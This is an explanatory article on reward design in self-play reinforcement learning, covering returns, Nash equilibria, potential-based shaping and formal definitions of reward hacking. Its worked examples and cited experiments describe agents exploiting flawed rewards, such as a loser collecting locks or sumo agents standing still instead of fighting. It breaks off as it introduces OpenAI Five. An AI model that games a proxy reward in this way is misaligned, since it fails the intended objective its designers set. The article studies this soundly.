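# Reward design and overfitting in self-play training

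## What is self-play, and what does the reward decide in it?

Self-play trains an artificial agent to play a game by having it play against current or earlier copies of itself, or against other agents learning alongside it. In a cooperative game, these are its partners instead. The designers write a rule that gives each player a numerical reward for what happens in the game, and training adjusts the agent to increase its reward. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, count Go, chess, poker and video games among the successes of self-play. Nobody shows the agent how to play, so its behaviour depends on the reward rule, the game as programmed and the opponents it meets, and designers can get any of these wrong.

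### Reward and return

Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step, the agent observes the situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and then the situation changes. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and it usually assigns probabilities to actions. In a given situation, it might give one action a 70% chance and another 30%.

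Training does not aim at the largest reward on the next step. It aims at the return, which adds up the rewards of the whole game and gives later ones less weight:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to race and wrestle one another, with $\gamma$ at 0.995 and a reward of 1,000 for a win. Measured from the start of the game, a win at step 100 therefore adds about 606 to the return, and a win at step 500 only about 82. So choosing $\gamma$ is already a small decision about behaviour, because a value below 1 makes a quick win worth more than a slow one.

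### Games with more than one player

"The best policy" has a clear meaning for an agent alone in a fixed environment, but not for an agent among other players, because each player's return depends on the policies of all the others (Ding, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The usual formal model for this situation is a Markov game, which Littman proposed in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) as a basis for learning with several agents. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the players' actions.

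Rock-paper-scissors is about the smallest example, with one state, one step and three actions. The winner gets +1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Playing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average reward of +1/4. Rock averages 0 and scissors −1/4. Paper is therefore the best response, the policy that does best against a fixed opponent.

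A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns on average at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. However, an equilibrium policy may not exploit a weak opponent. Against a player who always throws rock, it still averages 0, while always throwing paper would win every time.

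Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it, for two-player zero-sum games, as the payoff of a best response against the policy minus what the responding player would get at equilibrium. It is 1/4 for the player who throws rock half the time, 1 for a player who always throws rock, and 0 for the player who mixes all three moves evenly.

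### The self-play loop

Implementations differ a good deal in their details, but the loop has four steps.

1. **Play.** The training program picks an opponent from a stock of saved policies and runs complete games between it and the learning agent. Bansal and colleagues ran many games in parallel and collected 409,600 samples of play in each round.
2. **Score.** The reward function gives a reward for every step, and the program adds the rewards up into returns.
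3. **Update.** A learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more probable. Bansal and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that also discourages large jumps in the policy.
4. **Refresh the opponents.** The program saves the new policy, decides which saved policies the agent will meet next, and goes back to the start.

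The choice of opponent in step 4 can affect whether training settles. The simplest choice is always to use the latest copy. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with always throwing rock and finds the exact best response each time moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and never settles. Zhang and colleagues work through a better method, which keeps every earlier policy and trains against an equilibrium mixture of them. The agent again goes from rock to paper to scissors, but the stored policies then include all three, so the mixture is even, and the next policy the method adds is that even mixture. An alternative that takes less computation is to draw opponents at random from the earlier versions. Bansal and colleagues did this after finding that training against the most recent opponent let one agent pull ahead early, and the other could not recover.

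*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) applies the same loop. The learning agent races a frozen opponent, and its policy joins the pool of opponents once its Elo rating, a measure of skill computed from results, exceeds the previous best agent's by 10 points.

The main attraction of self-play is that an opponent of matching skill is always available. An agent learns little from an opponent that is far stronger or far weaker, but a copy of the agent matches its skill and improves as it does. Bansal and colleagues add that the difficulty comes from the players, so a simple environment can produce complicated behaviour. Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play* describes a program that started from random play and reached a strong intermediate level solely by playing itself. It came close to the world's best players once Tesauro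 added hand-crafted features. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined self-play with deep neural networks to master Go.

### What training actually maximises

One can write down the quantity that the loop pushes up:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{G}}\left[\,\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \hat{r}_t \right]$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average return of the policy $\pi$ under the written reward $\hat{r}$, in the simulator as built, $\hat{G}$, against opponents $\mu$ that the program draws from some collection $D$. The formula does not include the designers' intended objective, which is what they want the agent to do. They hope that $\hat{r}$, $\hat{G}$ and $D$ are close enough to it, and rock-paper-scissors shows how each can differ from what they intended.

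**A wrong reward.** Suppose the designers want an agent that wins, but add half a point every time a player throws rock, perhaps because early versions neglected it. The game is no longer zero-sum, and its equilibrium moves. Two copies of the agent are now in equilibrium when each plays rock 1/3 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/6. Every action then earns 1/6 of a point on average, bonus included, so neither copy gains by changing. The bonus for rock makes the agent play more paper, since paper beats the rock that the bonus encourages. Each copy scores better than it would at the equilibrium of the ordinary game, where both average 0, but it is worse at rock-paper-scissors, because an opponent who always throws scissors beats it by an average of 1/6 of a point per game.

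Suppose instead that the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the program that runs the games reveals one player's move before the other has committed to one. A policy that plays second can counter the revealed move and win every game. In a real match, both players throw at the same time, so the policy has no move to counter and is useless. The reward is for winning, as the designers intended, but the training game has different rules from the one they had in mind.

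**Wrong opponents.** Suppose finally that the reward and the rules are right, but every training opponent always plays rock. The agent learns to play paper, which scores +1 in every game, but then loses every game to a new opponent who plays scissors. Real training opponents are less extreme, but *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (2023) points out that they are earlier versions of the agent and lack diversity. In an early example from Littman, an agent trained against an identical learner in a small grid version of soccer won 99.5% of its games against a random player and none against an opponent trained to beat it. Ding considers it "highly unclear" whether many celebrated game-playing agents would hold up against opponents who adapt to them.

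### Reward hacking and overfitting to opponents

A wrong reward or a wrong game leads to reward hacking, in which the agent gets high reward in a way that fails the intended objective. This can happen even when every opponent is familiar. A wrong set of opponents leads to overfitting to opponents, in which the agent does well against the players it met in training and badly against others, although its behaviour may be just what the designers asked for.

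The two faults need different remedies. In the rock-bonus example, the designers have to remove the bonus. More training or more varied opponents would not help, because the flawed mix is an equilibrium of the game as they wrote it. The agent that plays paper already has a correct reward function, and it needs to train against an opponent that plays scissors. A single agent can have both faults at once.

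Neither fault necessarily shows up in the training score. In a zero-sum game with the same rules for both sides, any policy averages exactly 0 against a perfect copy of itself, so that score is no evidence of skill. Two players who always throw rock draw every game, and two who mix rock, paper and scissors evenly also average 0, even though always throwing rock is as exploitable as a strategy can be and mixing evenly can't be exploited. The rock-bonus agents do score above 0 against each other, and a designer who watched only that number would probably mistake it for progress.

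### Why designers pay for more than winning

Given these risks, the obvious policy is to use a competition reward, which depends only on the result of the game. In the simulated sumo of Bansal and colleagues, an agent that knocks its opponent down or pushes it out of the ring gets +1,000 and the opponent gets −1,000. The designer still has to choose how to score a draw. Here both agents get −1,000, which makes the game not quite zero-sum and a stalemate as bad as a defeat.

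The trouble with a pure competition reward is the start of training. A new policy acts more or less at random, and random action almost never wins a hard game. In the penalty shoot-out that Bansal and colleagues built, the kicker has to reach the ball and send it past a defender into the goal. Their humanoid body has 17 powered joints, and at first it cannot even walk. Bansal and colleagues call the chance of winning such games by random action "minuscule" and give no figure, but suppose it were one in a million and a game lasted 500 steps. A round of 409,600 steps would then contain about 820 games, and the kicker would score roughly once in 1,200 rounds. In all the other rounds every game would bring it the same −1,000 for failing, apart from small differences due to discounting. The update step works by comparing returns, and here it would have almost nothing to compare. An evenly matched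 opponent is no help at this stage, since two bodies that cannot stand up are evenly matched already. (Backgammon largely escapes the problem. It has no draws, so even two random players eventually produce a winner.)

Long games have a related difficulty, which *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) illustrates with soccer. If the only reward comes with a goal, the learner has to work out which of the many earlier actions deserve the credit, and this takes a very long time in a game with many states.

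Designers therefore add a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for intermediate events that they expect to lead to winning. Bansal and colleagues rewarded their agents at every step for behaviour such as standing upright and moving towards the goal. An agent that can stand and walk sometimes wins by accident, and it can then start to learn from the competition reward. They were wary of shaping because hand-designed rewards defeat the purpose of learning from competition, so they gradually reduced the shaping reward's weight to zero, a procedure known as annealing. In a typical run, the agents trained with it for only about 10–15% of the time. While it is in use, a shaping reward can also be a wrong reward of the rock-bonus kind, although Lu and colleagues proved that shaping rewards of one particular form do not change a game's Nash equilibria.

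## When does an extra reward change which strategy is best?

A shaping reward can make an agent pursue the rewarded intermediate event instead of the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm, quoted in Klassen's 2016 talk on Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

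Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that does this forever earns more than one that reaches the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did without the extra reward.

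### Bonuses that cancel

Ng and colleagues made this cure into a general rule. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which is roughly a guess at how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor that the agent uses in its return. Terminal states, in which the game ends, have potential 0.

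Suppose a game passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] \;=\; \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate potential appears twice in the sum and cancels. For example, the agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ when it arrives in $s_1$ and loses $\Phi(s_1)$ one step later, which discounting reduces to $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$. Only the first and last potentials remain, and since $\Phi(s_N)=0$, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence where the game starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

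A bonus with a fixed total can still help because it comes early. An agent that reaches a promising state finds out immediately, instead of hundreds of steps later when the game ends. Lu and colleagues show that the ideal potential is the value of each state under optimal play, because the agent then only has to look one step ahead. Nobody knows those values before training, so designers use estimates. In one test problem, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get the approximate number of steps remaining, and used the negative of that number as the potential.

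Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### From one agent to several

For games, Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping does not change the set of Nash equilibria. This holds for any number of players, and each player can have its own potential.

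The argument above also works for each player separately. If the other players' policies are fixed, player $i$'s return shifts by $-\Phi_i(s_0)$ whatever it does, so a change of policy that brought no gain before the shaping brings none after it. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) published a proof of this half in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* while the other paper was under review. A zero-sum game also stays zero-sum up to a constant, because each player's total changes by a fixed amount.

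Only Lu and colleagues proved that any shaping reward that does not come from a potential changes the equilibria of some game. They construct a game in which only one player's choice matters. That player can go straight to a final state or take a detour through a middle one. With such a shaping reward, the two routes can carry different bonuses. Suppose the detour's bonus is 4 points larger, and the original reward pays 2 points for going straight and nothing for the detour. The player goes straight in the original game, but in the shaped game the detour is 2 points better. The same construction works for a gap of any size, with the original reward set to half the gap.

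The theorem shows that a bonus of the wrong form changes the best strategy in some game, but not necessarily in every game. Such a bonus may be harmless in the game at hand, but the designer needs a separate argument to show it. The half point for throwing rock, in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, has the wrong form and does harm. That game has only one step, so a potential with value 0 at the end adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the reward for rock, paper and scissors alike, and cannot favour rock.

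### A potential left standing at the end

The potential must be 0 when the game ends, which is the easiest condition to miss. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first brings $100+10\gamma$ and entering the second brings $1000\gamma$, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

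The same mistake can create a new equilibrium in a game. Grześ uses a coordination game in which two players share a common reward. The first player can choose a safe route that gives a reward of 9. Otherwise both players reach a junction where each picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if the actions match and −10 if they differ. A mismatch is originally the worst outcome, but if the mismatched state keeps a potential of 30, a mismatch is worth 20 without discounting, and aiming for it becomes an equilibrium.

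Training programs often stop long games after a fixed number of steps. Grześ notes that the state where such a game stops also counts as a final state, even if play could have continued, so its potential must be 0 in that game.

The harm from the mistake is easier to see in a territory game. Suppose two players compete for a board of 100 tiles, and whoever holds more tiles at the end wins. A player can also lock tiles it holds. The designers give a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0.1 for each tile gained and 0.5 for each tile locked. If a player loses a tile or a lock, they subtract the reward they gave for it. They don't discount rewards, and both players start with no tiles.

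| | Winner: 51 tiles, 2 locks | Loser: 49 tiles, 10 locks |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Locks | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Result | +1 | −1 |
| **Return** | **7.1** | **8.9** |
| Return minus the opponent's | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Return with the potential cleared | +1 | −1 |

The loser has the higher return. A defeat scores 2 points less than a win, and each lock adds 0.5, so losing gives a higher return whenever it brings more than four extra locks and the tiles stay about equal. An agent that learns to collect locks and lose is maximising this reward correctly.

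A common fix is to subtract the opponent's reward from the agent's own, as OpenAI did for the agents it trained to play the video game Dota 2. This makes the game zero-sum, and it now takes the reward from eight locks, rather than four, to make up for a defeat. But the subtraction can't change which player gets the larger return in a given game. Here the loser still does, with +1.8 to the winner's −1.8. The players' interests are opposed, but they are competing for the larger total reward rather than for the win.

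Shrinking the bonuses only partly fixes the problem. With both halved, this winner leads by 4.05 to 3.95, but a loser with 12 locks would score 4.45 and be ahead again.

The tile and lock payments are already potential-based. The potential is $0.1 \times \text{tiles} + 0.5 \times \text{locks}$, and each payment is a change in it. The designers' only mistake was not resetting the potential to zero at the end of the game, when the winner still has 6.1 and the loser 9.9. If the last step subtracts these amounts, the returns are +1 and −1, and the agents still get early rewards for gaining and locking tiles.

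Setting the potential to 0 at the final step takes almost no code, and it works even for very elaborate potentials. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to play simulated football, using a potential from a model that compares images with text. The potential measures how closely an image of the match fits a sentence about good play. Ma, Wang and colleagues set it to 0 at the final step and prove that the equilibria do not change.

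### Other ways to lose the guarantee

**Different discount factors.** The potentials cancel only if the shaping reward and the agent's return use the same $\gamma$. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, trained up to eight agents to move items through a simulated factory. In most of their experiments, the shaping used $\gamma = 1$ and the learning algorithms used 0.95. With these values, at each step after the start of an episode, the agent keeps 5% of its current state's potential, discounted in the usual way. Staying in a state with potential 10 therefore earns the agent about half a point per step, which gives it a reason to linger in promising positions without ever using them.

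Ritz and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but judge that it made a negligible difference in practice, based on one scenario where the discount factors matched. That scenario also had a different number of agents and introduced emergency signals, so it is weak evidence about the discount factor alone. They also point out that nobody has proved their deep-learning algorithms find optimal policies anyway.

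**Rewards for what another player does or gets.** The potential can include the opponent's tile count because that count is part of the state, as long as the agent gets the change in the potential as its reward and the potential is 0 at the end. Adding the other player's reward, however, can change which strategy is best. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. With typical numbers, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

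If each player instead receives the sum of both players' rewards, mutual cooperation gives each of them 6, a single defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that summing the rewards may be the right engineering decision, but argues that designers should report it as a change to the problem, because it does more than speed up the solution. The outcome also depends on the original rewards. If a lone defector originally got 7 instead of 5, a single defection would give each player 7 after summing, and one player defecting while the other cooperates would be an equilibrium.

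**A potential that changes during training.** Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the first proofs assumed a state's potential stays the same throughout learning. This assumption restricts designers who learn the potential from data. The fix is to let the potential depend on time and to use the value each state had when the agent arrived in it. Each value is then still added once and subtracted once. According to Ma and colleagues, the 2012 paper proves that this version also leaves the equilibria of a game unchanged.

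A designer may sometimes want a bonus that is not potential-based, such as one that depends on everything the agent has done so far. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) shows how to convert complicated bonuses of this sort into a potential-based form that preserves the optimal policies. It also describes a method that anneals the bonus, as Bansal and colleagues did. Once the bonus's weight reaches zero, the original reward and its equilibria are restored, but the agent starts that last phase with any habits it learned under the bonus.

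### Which equilibrium, how soon, and whether at all

Keeping the set of equilibria fixed does not ensure that the agents find one. Devlin and Kudenko tested this on the coordination game above, which gives a reward of 10 for a match, −10 for a mismatch and 9 for the safe route. They ran the experiment 100 times for each kind of shaping, and in each run two agents learned independently for 100,000 games.

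Without shaping, the agents settled on the best equilibrium, a match, in 72% of runs. A potential that favoured matching raised this to 100%, while one that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, and those agents took the safe but worse route instead. Neither potential changed the equilibria, as the theorem requires, but each determined whether the agents reached the best one. Agents with the mismatching potential also settled sooner, after about 10,000 games compared with 29,000 without shaping.

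The same experiment also shows the theorem's benefit. In further runs, the agents got plain bonuses of 10 for entering the junction and 30 for entering the mismatch state, and kept them when they left. A mismatch was then worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and a match only 20, and the agents learned to mismatch. With potential-based shaping, even the bad kind, they never did so consistently.

Devlin and Kudenko attribute the effect to exploration. They prove that potential-based shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the agent's initial estimate of each state's value. This estimate determines what the agent tries first, and when several agents are learning, each agent's choices change what the others experience. With a single agent, a bad potential only slows learning, at least if the algorithm is guaranteed to find the optimum eventually.

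This is less of a problem in two-player zero-sum games, since all their equilibria give a player the same average payoff, as Lu and colleagues note. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will settle on an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a potential that is 0 at the end of the game adds the same constant to every move's payoff, so a learner that always switches to the exact best response keeps cycling as it did without shaping.

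### Rewards that are only roughly right

Many rewards are not a competition reward plus a potential. They are stand-ins, or proxies, for an objective that the designers can't write down exactly, and it would be reassuring if a proxy that is nearly right were safe to maximise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is so for a single agent. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

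$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy looks like an improvement under the proxy and is in truth a step back.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 although it is worth 2 to the owner, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms, because no list scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner.

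That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it cleans the bedroom and the kitchen 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, its true reward averages 1.8 but its proxy reward averages only 0.9. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that this happens for practically every pair of rewards. Over all random policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order, or if one gives every policy the same return and so can't guide training.

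The proof compares other policies with a mix of the best and worst ones. Suppose the two rewards agree on which policies are best and worst, and an agent tosses a weighted coin before each game to choose between them. By changing the weight, the agent can get an average reward any fraction of the way from worst to best, and that fraction is the same under both rewards. Now take another policy that is 40% of the way up under the true reward and 70% under the proxy. A mix that uses the best policy 55% of the time beats it under the true reward but loses to it under the proxy. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable unless every policy is the same fraction of the way up under both. Policies that can't toss a coin before the game need a longer proof, but the result is the same. Looking only at policies close to the proxy's optimum does not avoid the problem either.

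Potential-based shaping passes this test because it shifts all returns by the same constant, which doesn't change their ranking. The tile reward with its uncleared potential fails. Skalse and colleagues find an exception for finite sets of policies, such as all those that never act at random. For any such set, some proxies are safe without being equivalent to the true reward. This exception helps little in games like rock-paper-scissors, where playing well requires randomness.

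The definition is very strict, as its authors admit. A pair counts as hackable even if the disagreement shows up only in policies that training would never produce, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition of reward hacking closer to what designers worry about. It compares policies with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that arise under the reference policy, as average speed correlates with short commuting times. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the reference policy under the true reward.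 A policy that is only suboptimal therefore does not count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, and uses it to prove a guarantee for rewards corrected by its method.

All of these definitions concern one agent in a fixed environment, not several agents learning at once. A designer can still apply them to self-play by freezing the opponents and treating them as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this treatment is exact while the opponents are frozen but wrong as soon as they learn too.

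The rock bonus produces a policy that favors paper. Under the true reward, this policy does as well against a copy of itself as the even mixture does against its own copy, so comparing the two in self-play reveals no hacking. Comparing them against a player who always throws scissors does reveal it. Whether the bonus counts as hackable therefore depends on which opponents the designer holds fixed, which the definitions don't specify.

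## What do agents learn when they are paid for more than winning?

The shaping theorem shows that a bonus of the wrong form changes the best strategy in at least one game. Experiments are needed to tell whether the bonuses designers use change what agents do in practice, and Bansal and colleagues ran the first one for self-play. They trained some agents with a shaping reward that faded out early and others with one that lasted to the end of training, then made the two groups play each other.

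### A bonus for standing up

The experiment used two games. In the sumo game described earlier, a wrestler gets 1,000 points for a win and −1,000 for a defeat or a draw. The wrestlers are either two humanoids or two four-legged "ants". In kick-and-defend, the penalty shoot-out, a goal gives the kicker 1,000 points and the defender −1,000, and a successful defence reverses these scores. If the defender leaves its area in front of the goal, the game ends and the defender gets −1,000.

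At step $t$, the agents with the fading bonus received

$$r_t = \alpha_t\, s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the shaping reward and $R$ the competition reward. The bracket equals 1 on the last step, $T$, and 0 on every other step. The weight $\alpha_t$ falls linearly to 0 over 500 rounds of training in sumo and 1,000 in kick-and-defend, after which the agents receive only the competition reward. The comparison agents received the plain sum of shaping and competition reward throughout.

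In humanoid sumo, the shaping reward gives 5 points for each timestep the body is high enough to count as standing and takes away 5 otherwise. It also subtracts the distance from the centre of the ring and small penalties for effort and impacts. The agents that kept this reward learned little beyond standing and moving towards the centre.

In kick-and-defend, the shaping reward for defenders rewards them for standing in front of the goal. Defenders that kept it learned to stay upright but not to defend. The kicker's reward subtracts its distance from the ball and the ball's distance from the goal. A hard kick moves the ball closer to the goal but away from the kicker, whereas carrying the ball moves it towards the goal and keeps it close to the kicker. Kickers that kept the reward carried the ball towards the goal, and defenders trained with a shaping reward that faded beat them easily.

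Bansal and colleagues compared agents whose bonus faded with agents that kept it, averaging the results of 800 games at intervals during training. The agents with the fading bonus won "by a margin" in both versions of sumo and in both roles of kick-and-defend, though the paper plots the win rates as curves and gives no single figure. The agents that kept the bonus also needed more practice to learn.

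### Why standing pays

A rough calculation shows how a bonus of 5 points per step can outweigh a prize of 1,000. It illustrates the effect rather than reconstructing the training runs, and it leaves out the smaller reward terms. In it, a humanoid gets the bonus while upright, the discount factor is 0.995, as in the experiment, and a match ends in a draw after 500 steps. The time limit is a guess based on *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017), which used episodes of that length in a closely related sumo game.

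An agent can wait for a draw or start a fight that one side wins at step 100. The discounted returns, rounded to whole points, are as follows.

| Course of the match | Standing bonus | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand until the draw at step 500 | 918 | −82 | 837 |
| Fight and win at step 100 | 394 | +606 | 1,000 |
| Fight and lose at step 100 | 394 | −606 | −212 |

If the agent wins the fight with probability $p$, fighting is better when

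$$1000\,p - 212\,(1-p) > 837$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 0.865. With the competition reward alone, the condition is $606p - 606(1-p) > -82$, and $p$ only has to exceed about 0.43. That threshold is below one half because a draw costs as much as a defeat, only later.

Self-play tends to produce opponents of equal strength, so the case of $p = 0.5$ matters most. In that case, fighting earns 394 points on average and standing earns 837. The bonus therefore gives both wrestlers a common interest in leaving each other alone. But standing is safe only if the opponent stands too. An opponent trained on the competition reward has a strong incentive to attack, and an agent that has only practised standing has little experience of resisting.

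With a discount factor of 0.995, five points per step forever is worth $5/(1-0.995) = 1{,}000$ points, the same as the prize for an immediate win. Without discounting, standing would look even better, because staying upright for 500 steps and drawing would earn 1,500 points, as much as a certain win at step 100.

The result depends on the assumed time limit, since standing earns more than an even fight only if matches can last longer than about 240 steps. It also depends on the body. The ant gets only 1 point per step for standing, so the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.52, barely above an even chance. Ants with the fading bonus also beat those that kept it, so the standing bonus can't be the whole explanation. The penalty for leaving the centre of the ring and the slower learning may also have contributed.

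The calculation also suggests that a somewhat smaller bonus would not have been enough to make the humanoids fight. An even fight is worthwhile only when the bonus is below about 0.78 points per step, less than a sixth of its actual value. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 1, the fading reward does not reach the equivalent point until about round 433 of 500, so even the agents that later learned to wrestle had a reason to stand still before then.

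The agents could still keep their balance after they stopped receiving the bonus. Bansal and colleagues tested a sumo-trained humanoid without an opponent in simulated gusts of wind. In the weakest wind it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of a maximum of 500, while a humanoid trained alone to walk lasted 179. In the strongest wind, the sumo humanoid averaged 123 steps and the walker 95. The test is somewhat unequal because the walker had never practised being pushed, but it shows that competition can teach a skill without a permanent reward for it.

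*HARL-A* (2025), a benchmark for simulated robots, runs the stages of sumo training one after another instead of blending them. A robot first learns to walk, then to push a block out of the ring, and only then meets an opponent. Each of the first two stages has its own shaping reward.

### Bonuses that depend on success

Bansal and colleagues kept two extra rewards for the defender in kick-and-defend because they made the defending look more realistic. A defender that stops the kicker gets an extra 500 points if it touched the ball and another 500 if it is still standing at the end.

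A defender that lets in a goal gets neither bonus, so it cannot rely on bonuses alone, as the sumo agents did with the standing bonus. But the bonuses can still change which way of defending scores highest. Ignoring discounting, a defender that succeeds with probability $p$ and never earns a bonus averages $2000p - 1000$ points. One that succeeds with probability $q$ and always earns both when it succeeds averages $3000q - 1000$, which is higher whenever $q$ is above two thirds of $p$. A defender could therefore drop from a 90% success rate to 61% and still raise its average score. Nothing in the experiment indicates that this happened, and staying on its feet probably helps a defender succeed. The designers wanted defending to be realistic as well as successful, and the size of the two bonuses determines how much success an agent can give up for realism without lowering its average score.

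### Paying racing drones for progress

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, made a similar comparison with racing drones. They trained some drones alone and others in pairs, in each case with either a dense reward for progress or a sparse one tied mainly to the race.

The progress reward is based on how much closer the drone gets to the next gate at each step. The sparse reward gives 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind and 50 for completing a lap first, with penalties for crashing and for violent turns. On a track with six gates, a drone that leads for the whole lap gets 110 points and one that trails gets 30. The sparse reward is nearly a pure competition reward because it gives points only for events that a race requires, although the trailing drone still earns some.

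The progress reward worked well on open tracks. Drones trained alone with it completed 100% of their three-lap test runs on one simulated track and 98% on another, and flew faster laps than drones trained alone on the sparse reward. When Pasumarti and colleagues added obstacles that forced a drone to turn away from the next gate before reaching it, the drones trained on the progress reward completed no runs on either track.

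Between two gates, the progress reward is the change in a potential, the negative of the distance to the gate. A drone that takes a detour loses points on the way out and regains them on the way back, so apart from discounting, the detour doesn't change its total progress reward. By the theory of potentials, the best route should therefore hardly change. But a drone that hasn't found that route yet loses points immediately with every move around the obstacle, which can discourage it from exploring. Pasumarti and colleagues also blame the progress reward for restricting exploration.

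The drones trained in pairs on the sparse reward won an average of 91% of their simulated races against the other three kinds. Adding a dense reward for overtaking to the progress reward did not help, and often led to more defeats than the progress reward alone. Competition also contributed to the sparse-reward drones' success, since drones trained on the same reward without an opponent completed 98% of runs on the simpler track with obstacles but none on the harder one.

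The winning drones also slowed down once their opponent had crashed and their lead was safe, from an average of 5.9 to 5.3 metres per second. A reward for rapid progress would have kept encouraging them to take risks. The advantage was less clear in races with real drones. Drones trained with the sparse competitive reward and those trained alone on progress had the same average win rate, but each pairing raced only three times, which is too few to rank them.

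### OpenAI Five: a dense reward that worked

OpenAI Five, a much larger system, is a counterexample. It learned the video game Dota 2 through ten months of self-play on a dense reward, and in April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward in detail.

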